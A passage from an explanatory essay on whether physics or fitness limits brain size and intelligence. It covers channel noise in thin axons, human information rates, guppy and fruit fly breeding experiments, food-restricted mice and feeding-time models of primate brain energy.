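where 120 millivolts is the voltage that drives sodium inwards, C is the resistance of the open channel and A is the resistance of the axon to current that enters at that point. C is about 50 billion ohms. A grows by a factor of 2.8 each time the diameter halves. With the membrane values that Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, used for one of their model fibres, A is about 1 billion ohms at a diameter of 500 nanometres and 12 billion at 100 nanometres. The voltage rise is then 2.5 millivolts in the thicker fibre and 23 in the thinner one, which is enough to start a pulse. These are upper values, because most channels close before the voltage has risen that far.

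### How thin is too thin?

Rare, unusually long channel openings cause the problem. The usual equations for nerve pulses leave them out because they average over many copies of each channel, an assumption that suits large membranes (Howell, 2026). Laughlin and his colleague Aldo Faisal therefore wrote a simulator that treats every channel as a separate random switch. They used models because recording from fibres this fine is very hard.

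Faisal and Laughlin (2002) published their early results in a short abstract, *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*. In a simulated axon one millimetre long, a single channel could trigger a pulse once the diameter fell below 100 nanometres, and the axon then produced more than five accidental pulses a second. The rate hardly depended on the density of channels.

They published the full study with John White of Boston University in 2005 as *Ion-channel noise places limits on the miniaturization of the brain's wiring*. It modelled axons from the rodent cortex and from squid, which have different channels and work at very different temperatures. A passage quoted in *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological figures, counts accidental pulses as significant above 0.02 a second, or one every 50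 seconds. The pulses reached that rate at axon diameters between 150 and 300 nanometres. Another BioNumbers entry, *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, quotes critical diameters of 150 nanometres for the rodent axon and 200 for the squid. The researchers took the similarity as a sign that the threshold does not depend much on the details of the axon.

The rate rises steeply below the threshold. *Axon size matters*, a journal's short report on the 2005 study, calls the increase exponential. The table shows the simulated results beside the voltage rise from the cable calculation above.

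| Diameter of fibre | Largest voltage rise from one open channel | Result of the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 500 nm | 2.5 mV | Thicker fibres carry pulses reliably (2007) |
| 300 nm | 5 mV | Upper end of the range where accidental pulses appear (2005) |
| 200 nm | 9 mV | About one accidental pulse a second (2007) |
| 100 nm | 23 mV | More than five a second in thinner fibres (2002); communication breaks down somewhere between 100 and 80 nm (2007) |

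Fox's popular account differs from these results. Fox quotes Laughlin as saying that axons became "impossibly noisy" at about 150 to 200 nanometres. In the papers, accidental pulses become noticeable at those widths, and communication fails at about half those widths. Fox also reports that the brain's smallest axons probably produce about six accidental pulses a second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. The first figure fits the 2002 abstract. An exponential rise could well reach the second, but the 2007 paper gives no rate for axons thinner than 100 nanometres.

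O'Donnell and van Rossum found in *Spontaneous action potentials and neural coding in unmyelinated axons* that the accidental rate depends on the fibre's length as well as its width, and does not simply rise as the fibre gets longer. Giving one rate per diameter is therefore a simplification, and the rates in the table come from simulated fibres only a millimetre or two long.

### What noise does before the axon fails

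In the 2007 study, Faisal and Laughlin tested how well thin axons carry ordinary messages by sending the same 10-second input down the same simulated fibre 60 times. Only the random behaviour of the channels differed between runs, so any difference in the output came from channel noise. In a fibre 200 nanometres wide, the arrival time of a pulse varied by 0.38 milliseconds at the start and by about 0.6 milliseconds after 2 millimetres. The information in each pulse fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6 over the same distance. (One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options.) Even in the thinnest fibres, fewer than 1 in 100 pulses failed to arrive.

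They then changed the properties of the membrane and the channels by up to 50 per cent in either direction. The same effects appeared, or the axon became too noisy to use, or it stopped producing pulses at all. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of numbers, but weaker evidence about channels quite unlike those that animals have. A fibre with many more channels, each passing much less current, would be quieter, and a change of 50 per cent is only a small step towards such a fibre. Measurements would also help, and the paper lists several tests. One surprising prediction is that cooling an axon should make it noisier, because channels that open by accident would stay open longer.

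Noise limits the rest of the cell too. In *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, simulated cell compartments less than 5 micrometres across fired by accident more than 10 times a second, and those under 2 micrometres did so 30 times a second. By the paper's calculations, such small compartments also lack room for the mitochondria that would have to power their pulses.

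### Speed costs energy

Most axons in the brain are wider than noise alone would require, partly because thin axons are slow. *Action potential as a pressure pulse propagating in the axoplasm* (2009) argues for an unorthodox theory of the nerve pulse but quotes the standard measurements, in which a bare axon 1 micrometre wide carries pulses at about 1.3 metres a second. Speed in bare axons rises with the square root of width, so one 100 nanometres wide would carry them at about 0.4 metres a second.

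In Balasubramanian's trade-off, doubling an axon's width makes a pulse travel about 40 per cent faster but doubles the energy it uses. The energy doubles because the wider axon has twice as much membrane per millimetre, so twice as many ions must cross to change its voltage, and the cell must then pump them back. Since energy rises in proportion to width, and speed only with the square root of width, a pulse that travels twice as fast uses four times as much energy.

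Insulated fibres gain more speed from extra width, but thicker fibres take up more space. Fox's example is the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain. If it grew enough to keep the halves equally well connected as brains got larger, and its axons thickened enough to prevent delays, it would push the halves apart and cancel the gain.

Making signals more reliable also takes more energy. Channel openings and similar signalling events use energy and are random, and Schreiber (2002) notes that this randomness limits how much information they can transmit. By the formula from White and colleagues, halving the noise takes four times as many channels, and the cell must use energy to pump back the ions that pass through all of them. In the simplest model of a noisy signal, each fourfold increase in channels adds only about one bit to each reading.

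These calculations may explain why Laughlin expects diminishing returns instead of a hard limit. A cell can always gain speed or precision by using more energy and space, but each further gain takes more than the last. How much energy a species can use depends on its food, so diminishing returns could hold a brain at its fitness optimum while a better one remained physically possible.

### From one fibre to a whole brain

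Laughlin also says that neurons in the cortex use axons "pretty close to the physical limit". He means the limit for nerve fibres, not for thinking systems in general. The finding still bears on the neuron limit, because every brain that sends pulses through channels like ours faces the same noise. It rules out improving such a brain by continuing to make its axons thinner.

A rough calculation suggests that thinner axons in grey matter would bring only a modest gain, even if ion channels were noiseless. According to Faisal and Laughlin, the local axon branches of the cortex's main output cells average 300 nanometres in width, and a cubic millimetre of grey matter can hold up to 4 kilometres of axon. If all of it had that width, it would fill 28 per cent of the space. Shrinking it to 100 nanometres, where noise becomes ruinous, would make room for about a third more tissue in the same volume,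 and even axons of no width would make room for only 39 per cent more. At 100 nanometres, cells would lie 9 per cent closer together, but pulses would travel at 58 per cent of their original speed, so each trip would take about one and a half times as long.

The limit on fibre width also does not determine how many neurons a brain has or how they connect. People have roughly the same kinds of ion channel but differ in ability. Fox reports that in 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel and his colleagues at Utrecht found higher IQs in people whose brain areas communicate through fewer intermediate stops. Edward Bullmore's group at Cambridge tested 29 healthy people and found the best working memory in those with the most direct and fastest communication between areas. Both results are correlations, and 29 is a small sample, but they suggest that the way a brain is connected affects ability even when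 the components are the same.

Whether a brain uses its components fully is a separate question. An engineer cannot work out how fast a particular computer will run a particular program from the size of the smallest possible transistor alone. For the brain, one place to start is the estimate, mentioned earlier, that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second.

### Ten bits per second

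The estimate comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology. They take a task with a clear standard of success and count how many different correct actions a person could have produced in the time. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

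Typing might be slow because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked at perception. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. A scrambled cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible states, and a record holder took in the state of one in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds reached about 18 bits a second. Their figure of ten bits a second is a round number for examples that range from about 5, for pressing the right key when a light comes on, to between 30 and 50, for recognising objects.

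The senses can take in far more information than a person acts on. One cone cell, a light sensor in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the 6 million cones in one eye about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this total to a billion and divide it by the 10 bits a second of human behaviour, which gives a ratio of 100 million between sensory input and behavioural output. The optic nerve carries less than the cones, at most about 100 million bits a second, which is the figure Cochrane's group used for the eyes. A neuron in the cortex fires a few times a second and conveys about 2 bits with each pulse, so it can send roughly as much information per second as the whole person acts on.

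The ratio does not measure unused intelligence. A program that checks photographs for cats takes in millions of bits and puts out one, but it is not idle. Bits per second measure how much a person decides, and are a poor guide to how good the decisions are. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves after three minutes' thought produces at most 5 bits, or about 0.03 bits a second, and even perfect play would not raise that maximum.

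Zheng and Meister partly address this point by asking how many neurons such decisions need. A realistic model of a simple choice between two options, which reproduces many results from experiments on monkeys, uses 2,000 neurons. AlexNet, an early neural network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, had 650,000 units, the equivalent of a few square millimetres of cortex. Nothing obvious prevents the brain from running many such circuits side by side. But both tasks are much easier than planning or proving a theorem, and hard thinking may use many neurons for every bit.

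They also answer several objections. If photographic memory existed, people who had it should win memory contests, but the champions of those contests take in no more than about 10 bits a second. The feeling of seeing a whole scene in sharp detail is an illusion, because vision is poor a few degrees from the centre of gaze. They consider whether the brain absorbs much more without our noticing. Kittens raised among vertical stripes developed altered visual circuits, but the researchers estimate that the change amounted to about 2 bits.

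A stronger objection is that their method counts only the scored output of a task and treats the force and exact timing of a keystroke as noise. A typist also stays upright, breathes and corrects the movement of each finger, and the nervous system needs information from the body to do this. The total flow from senses to muscles must therefore be higher than 10 bits a second. How much higher is unclear, but deliberate choices matter more than posture for a question about intelligence.

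### Why people are slower than their neurons

Zheng and Meister find that single neurons perform well, which suggests that noisy components do not limit the speed of thought. A single optic nerve fibre can signal the timing of its preferred feature to within a millisecond. In one part of the monkey cortex, a single neuron told two images apart as well as the whole animal did. The brain also seems to keep few spare copies of the same neuron to average out errors, since the retina has only about one cell of each type for each point in the visual field. The simulations of thin axons suggest that noise has a small effect. If it removes a quarter of the information over 2 millimetres, a noiseless fibre would carry about a third more, far too little to explain a gap of many millions.

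Much of the gap arises because conscious thought handles tasks one at a time, whereas the eye processes a million signals in parallel. Chess grandmasters consider their candidate moves one after another, although a player who could examine a hundred at once would win many games. Psychologists often attribute this limit to a central resource that different thoughts compete for. Zheng and Meister reply that nobody has identified the resource, and that the prefrontal cortex, an area important for planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains.

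One of their suggestions is that human thought may have inherited the way early nervous systems steered an animal towards food. An animal is only ever in one place, so it needs to choose only one path at a time. They add that our ancestors lived where the world changes slowly enough to survive on 10 bits a second. They call this answer tautological, and it does not explain how the brain imposes the restriction. But it fits the idea of a fitness optimum, because selection does not favour faster thinking where it brings no extra offspring.

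If Zheng and Meister are right about the history, the restriction comes from how the brain is organised, and the same cells arranged differently might follow several lines of thought at once. That would put the neuron limit well above human ability. But they also consider that the neurons may be doing more work than is apparent. Making tea takes some 45 small actions, and the brain may need billions of cells to switch between such tasks and route the right signals to each. Most experiments would miss this because they train an animal to repeat one or two simple choices. Zheng and Meister propose testing the idea by recording from the prefrontal cortex while an animal moves quickly through many different tasks, as it would in ordinary life.

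## Experiments that breed larger brains or restrict an animal's food

If a species' brain were already at a physical maximum, nobody could breed a bigger one that worked better. If natural selection had instead stopped the brain at a fitness optimum, a breeder could still enlarge it, but the larger-brained animals should have fewer offspring. Biologists have tried breeding for larger brains in Trinidadian guppies, which go through two or three generations a year in the wild.

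### Breeding guppies for brain size

Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues at Uppsala University reported the experiment in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs* (2013) and described the breeding procedure again in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (2015). They began with three separate populations of 75 breeding pairs, all descended from wild fish that had lived among many predators.

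Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so the researchers let each pair produce at least two broods before killing the parents and weighing their brains. Because longer fish have heavier brains, they compared each brain with the weight expected for a fish of that length, then added the two parents' differences. Offspring of the top quarter of pairs founded a large-brained line, and offspring of the bottom quarter founded a small-brained line. The researchers did this in three populations, which produced six lines. In later generations they bred from the 30 most extreme pairs and never mated full siblings.

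The lines quickly diverged in brain size. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* gives the difference in relative brain size for the early generations. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) reports brain weight measured in the fifth generation.

| Generation of selection | Difference between large- and small-brained females | Difference between large- and small-brained males |
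|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 10.3% | 7.8% |
| 4 | not measured | 13.8% (a sample of 36 fish) |
| 5 | 15.4% | not measured |

All three populations responded in the same way. According to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, this suggests that the fish already carried genetic variants for a different brain size. Selection in the wild guppies' streams had therefore not favoured those variants enough to spread them.

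The percentages in the table are differences between lines bred for larger and smaller brains. The experiment had no unselected lines, so part of each difference may come from brains that shrank. Fong, Rogell and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid mosaic brain evolution under artificial selection for relative telencephalon size*, later included unselected lines when they bred guppies for a large or small telencephalon, the front part of the brain and a centre for learning in fish. After four generations, telencephalon size differed between the large and small lines by 10.1 per cent in females and 9.5 per cent in males.

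In females, about two thirds of that difference lay between the large line and the unselected fish, so most of it came from the telencephalon getting larger in the large line. The comparison between those two groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Fong and colleagues also measured females from 16 wild populations in Trinidad, and the females bred for a large telencephalon on average had a larger one than the wild females did.

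A guppy's brain, like a mouse's, is clearly not at the limit of what nerve cells can do. Selective breeding enlarged guppy brains beyond their size in wild populations within a few years, without changing the brain's basic plan. The brain size that maximizes a guppy's fitness is therefore below the largest its design allows. The experiments don't show how far below, because the lines were still diverging when the measurements stopped.

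### The number test

A bigger brain might not work better, so the researchers tested whether the fish could learn to tell four symbols from two. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013), a reply to critics, describes the method. During training, the researchers placed a card with four symbols on one side of the tank and a card with two on the other, and put food beside only one of the two numbers. They then showed the cards without food and noted which side each fish swam to first.

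In training, one card had four symbols of 0.25 square centimetres each and the other had two of 0.5, so the symbols on both cards covered the same total area. In the test, every symbol measured 0.375 square centimetres. A fish could not succeed by learning total area, which was equal in training, or symbol size, which was equal in the test.

Large-brained females did better than small-brained females. If brain size made no difference, chance would produce a gap like this in about 6 of every 1,000 such experiments. The males showed no such advantage, and one likely reason is that food motivates them less. In the 2015 study, a female ate about 42 pellets at a feeding and a male about 3. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning*, Kotrschal's group rewarded males with access to a female, and the large-brained males learned their way through a maze faster. National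 Geographic's article on the experiment, *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal costs of big brains*, suggests that females may also notice black symbols more readily because they choose mates by their black spots.

Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, two biologists who study animal cognition, doubted that the number test measured learning ability at all. According to the reply by Kotrschal and colleagues, their main objections were these:

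- Small-brained fish may have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to learn. Kotrschal's group answer that the fish got no other food and ate every day. In a separate trial with 24 females, the two kinds of fish did not differ reliably in how often they took a new food.
- Large-brained fish may simply prefer four symbols to two. The researchers had tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no reliable preference.
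- Large brains need more energy, so their owners may have been hungrier and keener to learn. The answer is again that they did not eat more often.
- Symbols may be more noticeable to large-brained fish, which have a larger visual area, while small-brained fish may search by smell. Kotrschal's group reply that a shift between senses should change the proportions of the brain, and the proportions were the same in both lines.

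The first three replies rest on finding no reliable difference, and small samples can easily miss a real one. In the 2015 study, which tested more fish, large-brained females ate 47 pellets at a feeding and small-brained females ate 37. With so few tanks, this gap could be due to chance, but it leaves the hunger objection partly open. The reply about smell is stronger, and Marhounová and colleagues mention a later finding that the two lines have equally sharp vision.

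The lines also differ in temperament, which makes their test scores harder to interpret. *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* (Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues, 2014) reports that large-brained guppies are more "proactive", meaning bolder and less easily stressed, and release less of the stress hormone cortisol. A calm fish in a strange tank could score better than a nervous one without being any cleverer.

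### A test with mixed results

Large-brained fish don't consistently do better on tasks with a food reward, as would be expected if temperament or hunger explained all the differences in performance. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, trained 96 females from the seventh generation to push aside a red or yellow disc to reach food. After 30 trials, the large-brained females chose correctly 98 per cent of the time and the small-brained females 93 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce.

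The researchers then switched the rewarded colour ten times. An animal that has learned the rule ("if the old colour fails, try the other") should recover faster with each switch, but neither line did. Both made more errors as the switches went on, and by the end of the last round they chose correctly only 63 and 68 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

Larger brains did help in two narrower ways. Within each round, the large-brained fish learned the new colour faster. They also made more mistakes on the first trial after each two-day break, because they went back to the previously rewarded colour. Boussard and colleagues interpreted these mistakes as a sign of better memory. Stubbornness would cause the same mistakes, but it would also make the fish slower to learn the new colour.

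The extra brain tissue improved some kinds of learning but did not change the most demanding kind. I would not call this a gain in general intelligence, which would have to appear across many different tasks. Boussard and colleagues suggest that the brain differences they bred were too small to produce the differences in strategy seen between species.

### What the larger brains cost

The large-brained lines had smaller guts, by 8 per cent in females and 20 per cent in males. This fits the expensive-tissue hypothesis, the idea that an animal must offset the energy its brain uses by using less in other energy-hungry organs. The large-brained fish also produced 19 per cent fewer offspring, according to National Geographic.

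Later studies of the same lines looked for other disadvantages of larger brains. In the 2015 study, the researchers raised 72 newborn fish in separate tanks. Large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, though males did not, and after two years fish from the two lines were the same size. The researchers estimate from the growth curves that a small-brained female could start breeding a week earlier. They found no sign that large-brained fish made up for their smaller guts by digesting food better. However, they had only 12 measurements of digestion, because guppies produce very little dung, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

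Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn (2016), in *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses*, tested the immune systems of fish bred for large or small brains. They paired fish from the two lines and swapped a single scale between them. A healthy fish attacks the foreign scale, so the researchers scored the swelling and cloudiness around it for eight days. Small-brained fish reacted more strongly, which suggests a better innate defence, the fast and general kind. Three weeks later, the researchers swapped scales between the same pairs again to test the adaptive defence, which learns from earlier contact, and found no difference between the lines.

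Large-brained guppies also died younger. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept 60 fish, each alone in a tank, with almost as much food as they could eat and no predators. Large-brained fish lived 1,044 days on average and small-brained fish 1,274, so the large-brained fish lived 18 per cent shorter lives. The figure in the paper's summary is 22 per cent, which is how much longer the small-brained fish lived.

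These drawbacks were measured in safe tanks, where a fish gains little from being clever. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that in a seminatural setting with predators, large-brained females survived 13.5 per cent longer than small-brained ones, but large-brained males had no such advantage. Large-brained females also spend less time on predator inspection, in which guppies swim up to a predator to look at it.

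We can set the largest measured cost against this benefit, very roughly. Suppose a female's lifetime output depends only on how many young she has at a time and how long she survives among predators. With 19 per cent fewer young and 13.5 per cent more time, a large-brained female would leave

0.81 × 1.135 ≈ 0.92

times as many offspring as a small-brained one, or 8 per cent fewer. A later start to breeding would widen the deficit, and finding better food or better mates would narrow it. The sum also mixes results from quite different settings, so its main use is to show that the measured costs are large enough to explain why guppies in the wild do not have bigger brains.

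Fong and colleagues counted the first broods of the guppies they had bred for a large telencephalon and found no drop in the number of offspring. They suggest that evolution could enlarge the parts of the brain that matter most for thinking with fewer drawbacks than enlarging the whole brain. The result is weak support for this idea, though it may be right. The telencephalon makes up only 17 per cent of a guppy's brain by weight, so enlarging it by a tenth adds less than 2 per cent to the whole. If each added milligram reduced the number of offspring as much as in the earlier lines, the loss would be about 4 per cent, which a count of first broods could easily miss.

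Researchers outside the group welcomed the experiment, with some reservations. Karin Isler, who studies brain evolution at the University of Zurich, called it the strongest evidence that brain size directly affects cognitive ability within a species. The year before, she had led a study of mammals that found no link between brain size and the size of other organs, although big-brained species carried less fat. Leslie Aiello, who first proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis with Peter Wheeler, was "a bit concerned" about applying the conclusion beyond guppies. She wanted to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice, because species may meet the energy demands of large brains in different ways.

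### Fruit flies bred for learning

In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (2002), Frédéric Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki, then at the University of Fribourg, bred flies for learning instead of brain size. They offered the flies two places to lay eggs, one flavoured with orange and the other with pineapple, with bitter quinine in one of them. Hours later the flies chose again without the quinine, and those that still avoided the flavour previously paired with it contributed more offspring to the next generation.

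From about the 15th of 51 generations, the selected flies clearly avoided the flavour that had been bitter. They also did better with flavours that were new to them, so they had not merely evolved a dislike of orange or pineapple. Mery and Kawecki traced the improvement to faster learning and longer memory.

*A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003) measured the disadvantage that came with improved learning. Larvae, the young flies, competed for limited food with larvae of a standard strain. In every replicate, larvae from the populations with improved learning competed less well than larvae from unselected populations. The larvae had not yet chosen anywhere to lay eggs, so the disadvantage came from having the ability and did not depend on using it.

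Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for learning survived from egg to adult as well as other flies in a test without that competition, but their adult lives were 15 per cent shorter. This is close to the 18 per cent loss of lifespan in guppies, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. Flies that other researchers had bred for long life were almost 40 per cent worse at learning when young.

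Unlike the guppies, the flies were not selected for larger brains, yet they got better at learning, so a population can have room to learn better at much the same brain size. But linking a flavour with bitterness is far simpler than planning or reasoning, and the human brain, which selection has been enlarging for millions of years, may have less room left for such improvement than a fly's.

### Mice on short rations

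Breeding changes a brain over generations, but an animal can also change within weeks how much energy its brain uses. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) restricted the food of male mice until the mice weighed about 15 per cent less than normal, then kept them at that weight for two to three weeks. The researchers then recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex, which handles sight, and compared them with neurons of well-fed mice.

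In the hungry mice, the channels at the neurons' synapses let in less current, which cut the energy the synapses used by 29 per cent. The neurons still fired as often as before, because a smaller current was enough to make them fire. Their resting voltage had moved closer to the level at which they fire, and their membranes resisted current more.

The same adjustment amplified random fluctuations. A neuron in the visual cortex responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle. In the hungry mice this preference was 32 per cent broader, so each neuron's response indicated the angle less precisely. The mice could still tell very different angles apart but did worse when the angles were similar.

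Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, so leptin levels fall as an animal loses fat, and this fall was the signal for the saving. When the researchers gave leptin to food-restricted mice, the neurons regained their precision even though the mice had not regained their weight. The cells could evidently have powered precise vision all along. This suggests that the brain adjusts its precision to the body's reserves well before it runs out of fuel.

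It also qualifies the earlier claim that the body cannot reduce the brain's energy supply during starvation, since the total supply may be protected while one region uses less. The effect is not universal even among mice. In a follow-up study, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (2024), Padamsey and colleagues found that food restriction did not reliably change energy use or precision in the visual cortex of females, whose leptin had not fallen significantly either.

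The experiment directly shows, in a living mammal, the trade-off between energy and precision that Laughlin and others calculated for single nerve fibres. It bears on the fitness optimum because it shows a brain saving energy by running below the precision its cells can reach. But the researchers only reduced the mice's energy budget from the well-fed level and then restored it, so they could not estimate how much more precise a mouse's vision could become on a budget above that level. They also did not count offspring, so we have to infer that saving energy this way helps a mouse reproduce.

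### Is brain size a good measure?

The guppy studies all use brain size as a stand-in for mental ability. Healy and Rowe had questioned that practice in comparisons between species before the guppy experiment began. Marhounová and colleagues note that parrot and songbird brains hold on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same weight. Ants and bees manage complex societies with brains the size of a pinhead. Kotrschal's group replied that many studies link brain size with cognitive ability, and that the matter is "not really a controversial issue".

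Breeding for heavier brains added neurons and not just bulk, such as water or supporting cells. Marhounová and colleagues took 53 females from the fifth generation, broke up the brain tissue into a liquid of loose cell nuclei, stained those that belonged to neurons and counted samples under a microscope. Large-brained females had 11.9 per cent more neurons than small-brained ones, packed about as densely, and the telencephalon also had more neurons. The larger brains were therefore enlarged versions of the smaller ones. Marhounová and colleagues compare this with Herculano-Houzel's work on the human brain, which resembles a scaled-up version of smaller primate brains.

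The link between brain size and neuron number is weaker for individual fish. Brain weight accounted for only 47 per cent of the variation in neuron number, and the females with the largest brains did not always have the most neurons. The link is much weaker still in laboratory mice and captive geckos. Marhounová and colleagues suspect that captivity is the cause, because captive animals face less pressure to use their brains well. They expect a stronger link in the wild but have not yet tested this.

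The measure works for comparing groups of one species that have been bred to differ, works less well for individuals, and can fail badly between distant species. Counting neurons instead also has limits because, as Marhounová and colleagues acknowledge, the connections between neurons, the distances between them and the speed of their signals also matter. A limit on brain weight therefore only loosely limits the number of neurons, and it limits ability even more loosely.

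## Models of the brain size that leaves the most offspring

Researchers can't breed people for larger brains and count their children, the way biologists did with guppies, so they start from the energy a brain uses. They calculate which brain sizes a body could feed or, in more ambitious models, which size would leave the most offspring.

### The energy a human brain uses

A brain running on 20 watts uses about 410 kilocalories a day. *First Bites*, an article on feeding infants, puts the figure at 600. It also reports that the brains of other primates use less than 10 per cent of the body's energy at rest, while the human brain uses 25 per cent. A human newborn's brain uses 70 to 75 per cent, according to *Man the Fat Hunter*, a study of diet in human evolution.

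The anthropologist Richard McElreath notes in *Sizing up human brain evolution* (2018) that the brain stops growing by the age of ten, long before the body matures. Researchers have proposed that the demands of this early growth delay the growth of the rest of the body, keeping children small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer.

The brain's energy use depends mainly on how many neurons it has, and *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that it rises in direct proportion to that number. Humans have 86 billion neurons, according to a newer count than Fox's round 100 billion. At 20 watts, the human brain uses about 5 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons.

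### Where the energy could have come from

Humans and chimpanzees use nearly the same amount of energy at rest per kilogram of body weight, although the human brain is three times as large. Some other part of the human body must therefore use less. Aiello and Wheeler proposed in their expensive-tissue hypothesis of 1995 that this part is the gut. *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* describes their argument that a smaller, less specialised gut could digest our ancestors' improved diet, and that the energy saved went to the brain.

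If this were a general rule, large-brained mammals would have small guts for their size. In the 2011 mammal study already mentioned, Navarrete, Isler and colleagues compared 100 species, including 23 primates, and found no such pattern after controlling for fat-free body mass. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* treats this result as a refutation of the hypothesis. It does refute a general rule, but one lineage could still have followed Aiello and Wheeler's route when its diet changed, and the large-brained guppies did have smaller guts.

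Isler and Carel van Schaik proposed a broader account, the expensive-brain hypothesis. An animal can feed a larger brain by taking in more energy or by using less for something else, which can be growth and reproduction rather than another organ. *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*, a review, adds that brains tend to be larger where the energy supply is richer or steadier. Slower growth and reproduction directly reduce the number of offspring, so a model of the fitness optimum should count them against a larger brain.

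*The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* considers three explanations of how mammals support large brains and finds that none works for all mammals. It finds good support for the idea that, in large-brained apes and humans, the energy a mother can supply early in her offspring's life limits the size of its brain.

*Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* found that two kinds of rodent had smaller brains in high-mountain populations than in populations lower down. The study suggests this is because a large brain is harder to supply with oxygen and fuel at altitude, so the disadvantage of extra brain tissue outweighs the benefit at a smaller size. If so, the optimal brain size fell without any change in the rodents' neurons.

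### How many hours a day must an ape eat?

In 2012 Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel treated the energy problem as a problem of time. A large ape needs more food than a small one, but it also gathers more per hour. According to *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, a reply to their model, they used the feeding hours and body weights of 10 non-human primates to estimate that the calories an animal takes in per hour rise with its weight to the power 0.526.

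An ape's energy needs rise faster with weight than its hourly intake does. By Kleiber's rule, the energy an animal uses at rest rises with its weight to the power 0.75. Doubling an ape's weight therefore raises its needs by 68 per cent but its intake per hour by only 44 per cent, so it has to eat for 17 per cent longer. Neurons add to these needs, so a heavier body leaves less feeding time to support a large brain.

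A simplified version of the model, with round numbers, fits in one line:

hours = (70 × M^0.75 + 5 × N) / (27 × M^0.526)

Here M is body weight in kilograms and N is the number of neurons in billions. The first term in the numerator is what the body needs by Kleiber's rule and the second is what the brain needs, both in kilocalories a day. The denominator is the kilocalories gathered per hour. The 27 is chosen so that a 120-kilogram gorilla with 30 billion neurons eats for 8 hours a day, the time and neuron count given in *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*. The table applies the formula to a 60-kilogram ape.

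| Neurons | Hours on raw wild food | Hours if food yields a tenth more per hour | Hours if food yields twice as much per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion (as in a gorilla) | 7.1 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| 86 billion (as in a human) | 8.3 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| 172 billion | 10.2 | 9.3 | 5.1 |

If an ape can eat for at most 8 hours a day, because it also has to travel, rest and digest, then a 60-kilogram ape on raw food could feed about 70 billion neurons, fewer than we have. Although this limit follows from energy needs and the length of a day, it is very sensitive to how much energy the ape gets per hour of eating. With a tenth more, the same ape could feed about 110 billion neurons, and with twice as much, about 440 billion. The limit rises so much because the rest of the body needs no more energy than before, so all the extra can go to the brain.

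Cooking is one way to get more energy per hour, because cooked food is easier to digest and yields more calories than the same food raw. *First Bites* quotes an estimate that people would need to eat for 12 hours a day on the raw diet of other primates, whereas they actually eat for about one. The simplified formula gives 8.3 hours, but by either estimate, the way people get food has greatly raised the limit. The one-hour figure excludes time spent hunting, farming and cooking.

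According to the reply to the feeding-hours model, other changes in diet could have had the same effect as cooking. The 10 primates in the original estimate ate mostly fruit and leaves, and the estimate does not account for early humans who ate more meat and fat. The reply repeats the calculation without tying calories per hour to body weight, and concludes that human brains grew independently of fire and cooking. *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* proposes that our ancestors let microbes break down their food before eating it. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for human history but little for the limit on brain size, because in each account the limit rises when food yields more energy for the same effort.

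The feeding-hours model does not include any relationship between brain size and skill. Calories found per hour depend only on body weight, so an ape with three times as many neurons finds food no faster, and its larger brain only uses more energy. The model can therefore estimate the largest brain an ape could feed, but not the brain size that leaves the most offspring, which also depends on what the neurons do for the animal.

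### A model that counts offspring

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a model in which the brain uses energy and also helps to obtain it. The model follows a female from birth to menopause. Her energy budget at each age depends on her weight and on how successfully she gets food. She first uses this energy to maintain her existing tissue, then divides what is left between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body.

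This division of energy at each age is the trait that evolves. The model searches for a schedule that no slightly different schedule could beat, where the measure of success is

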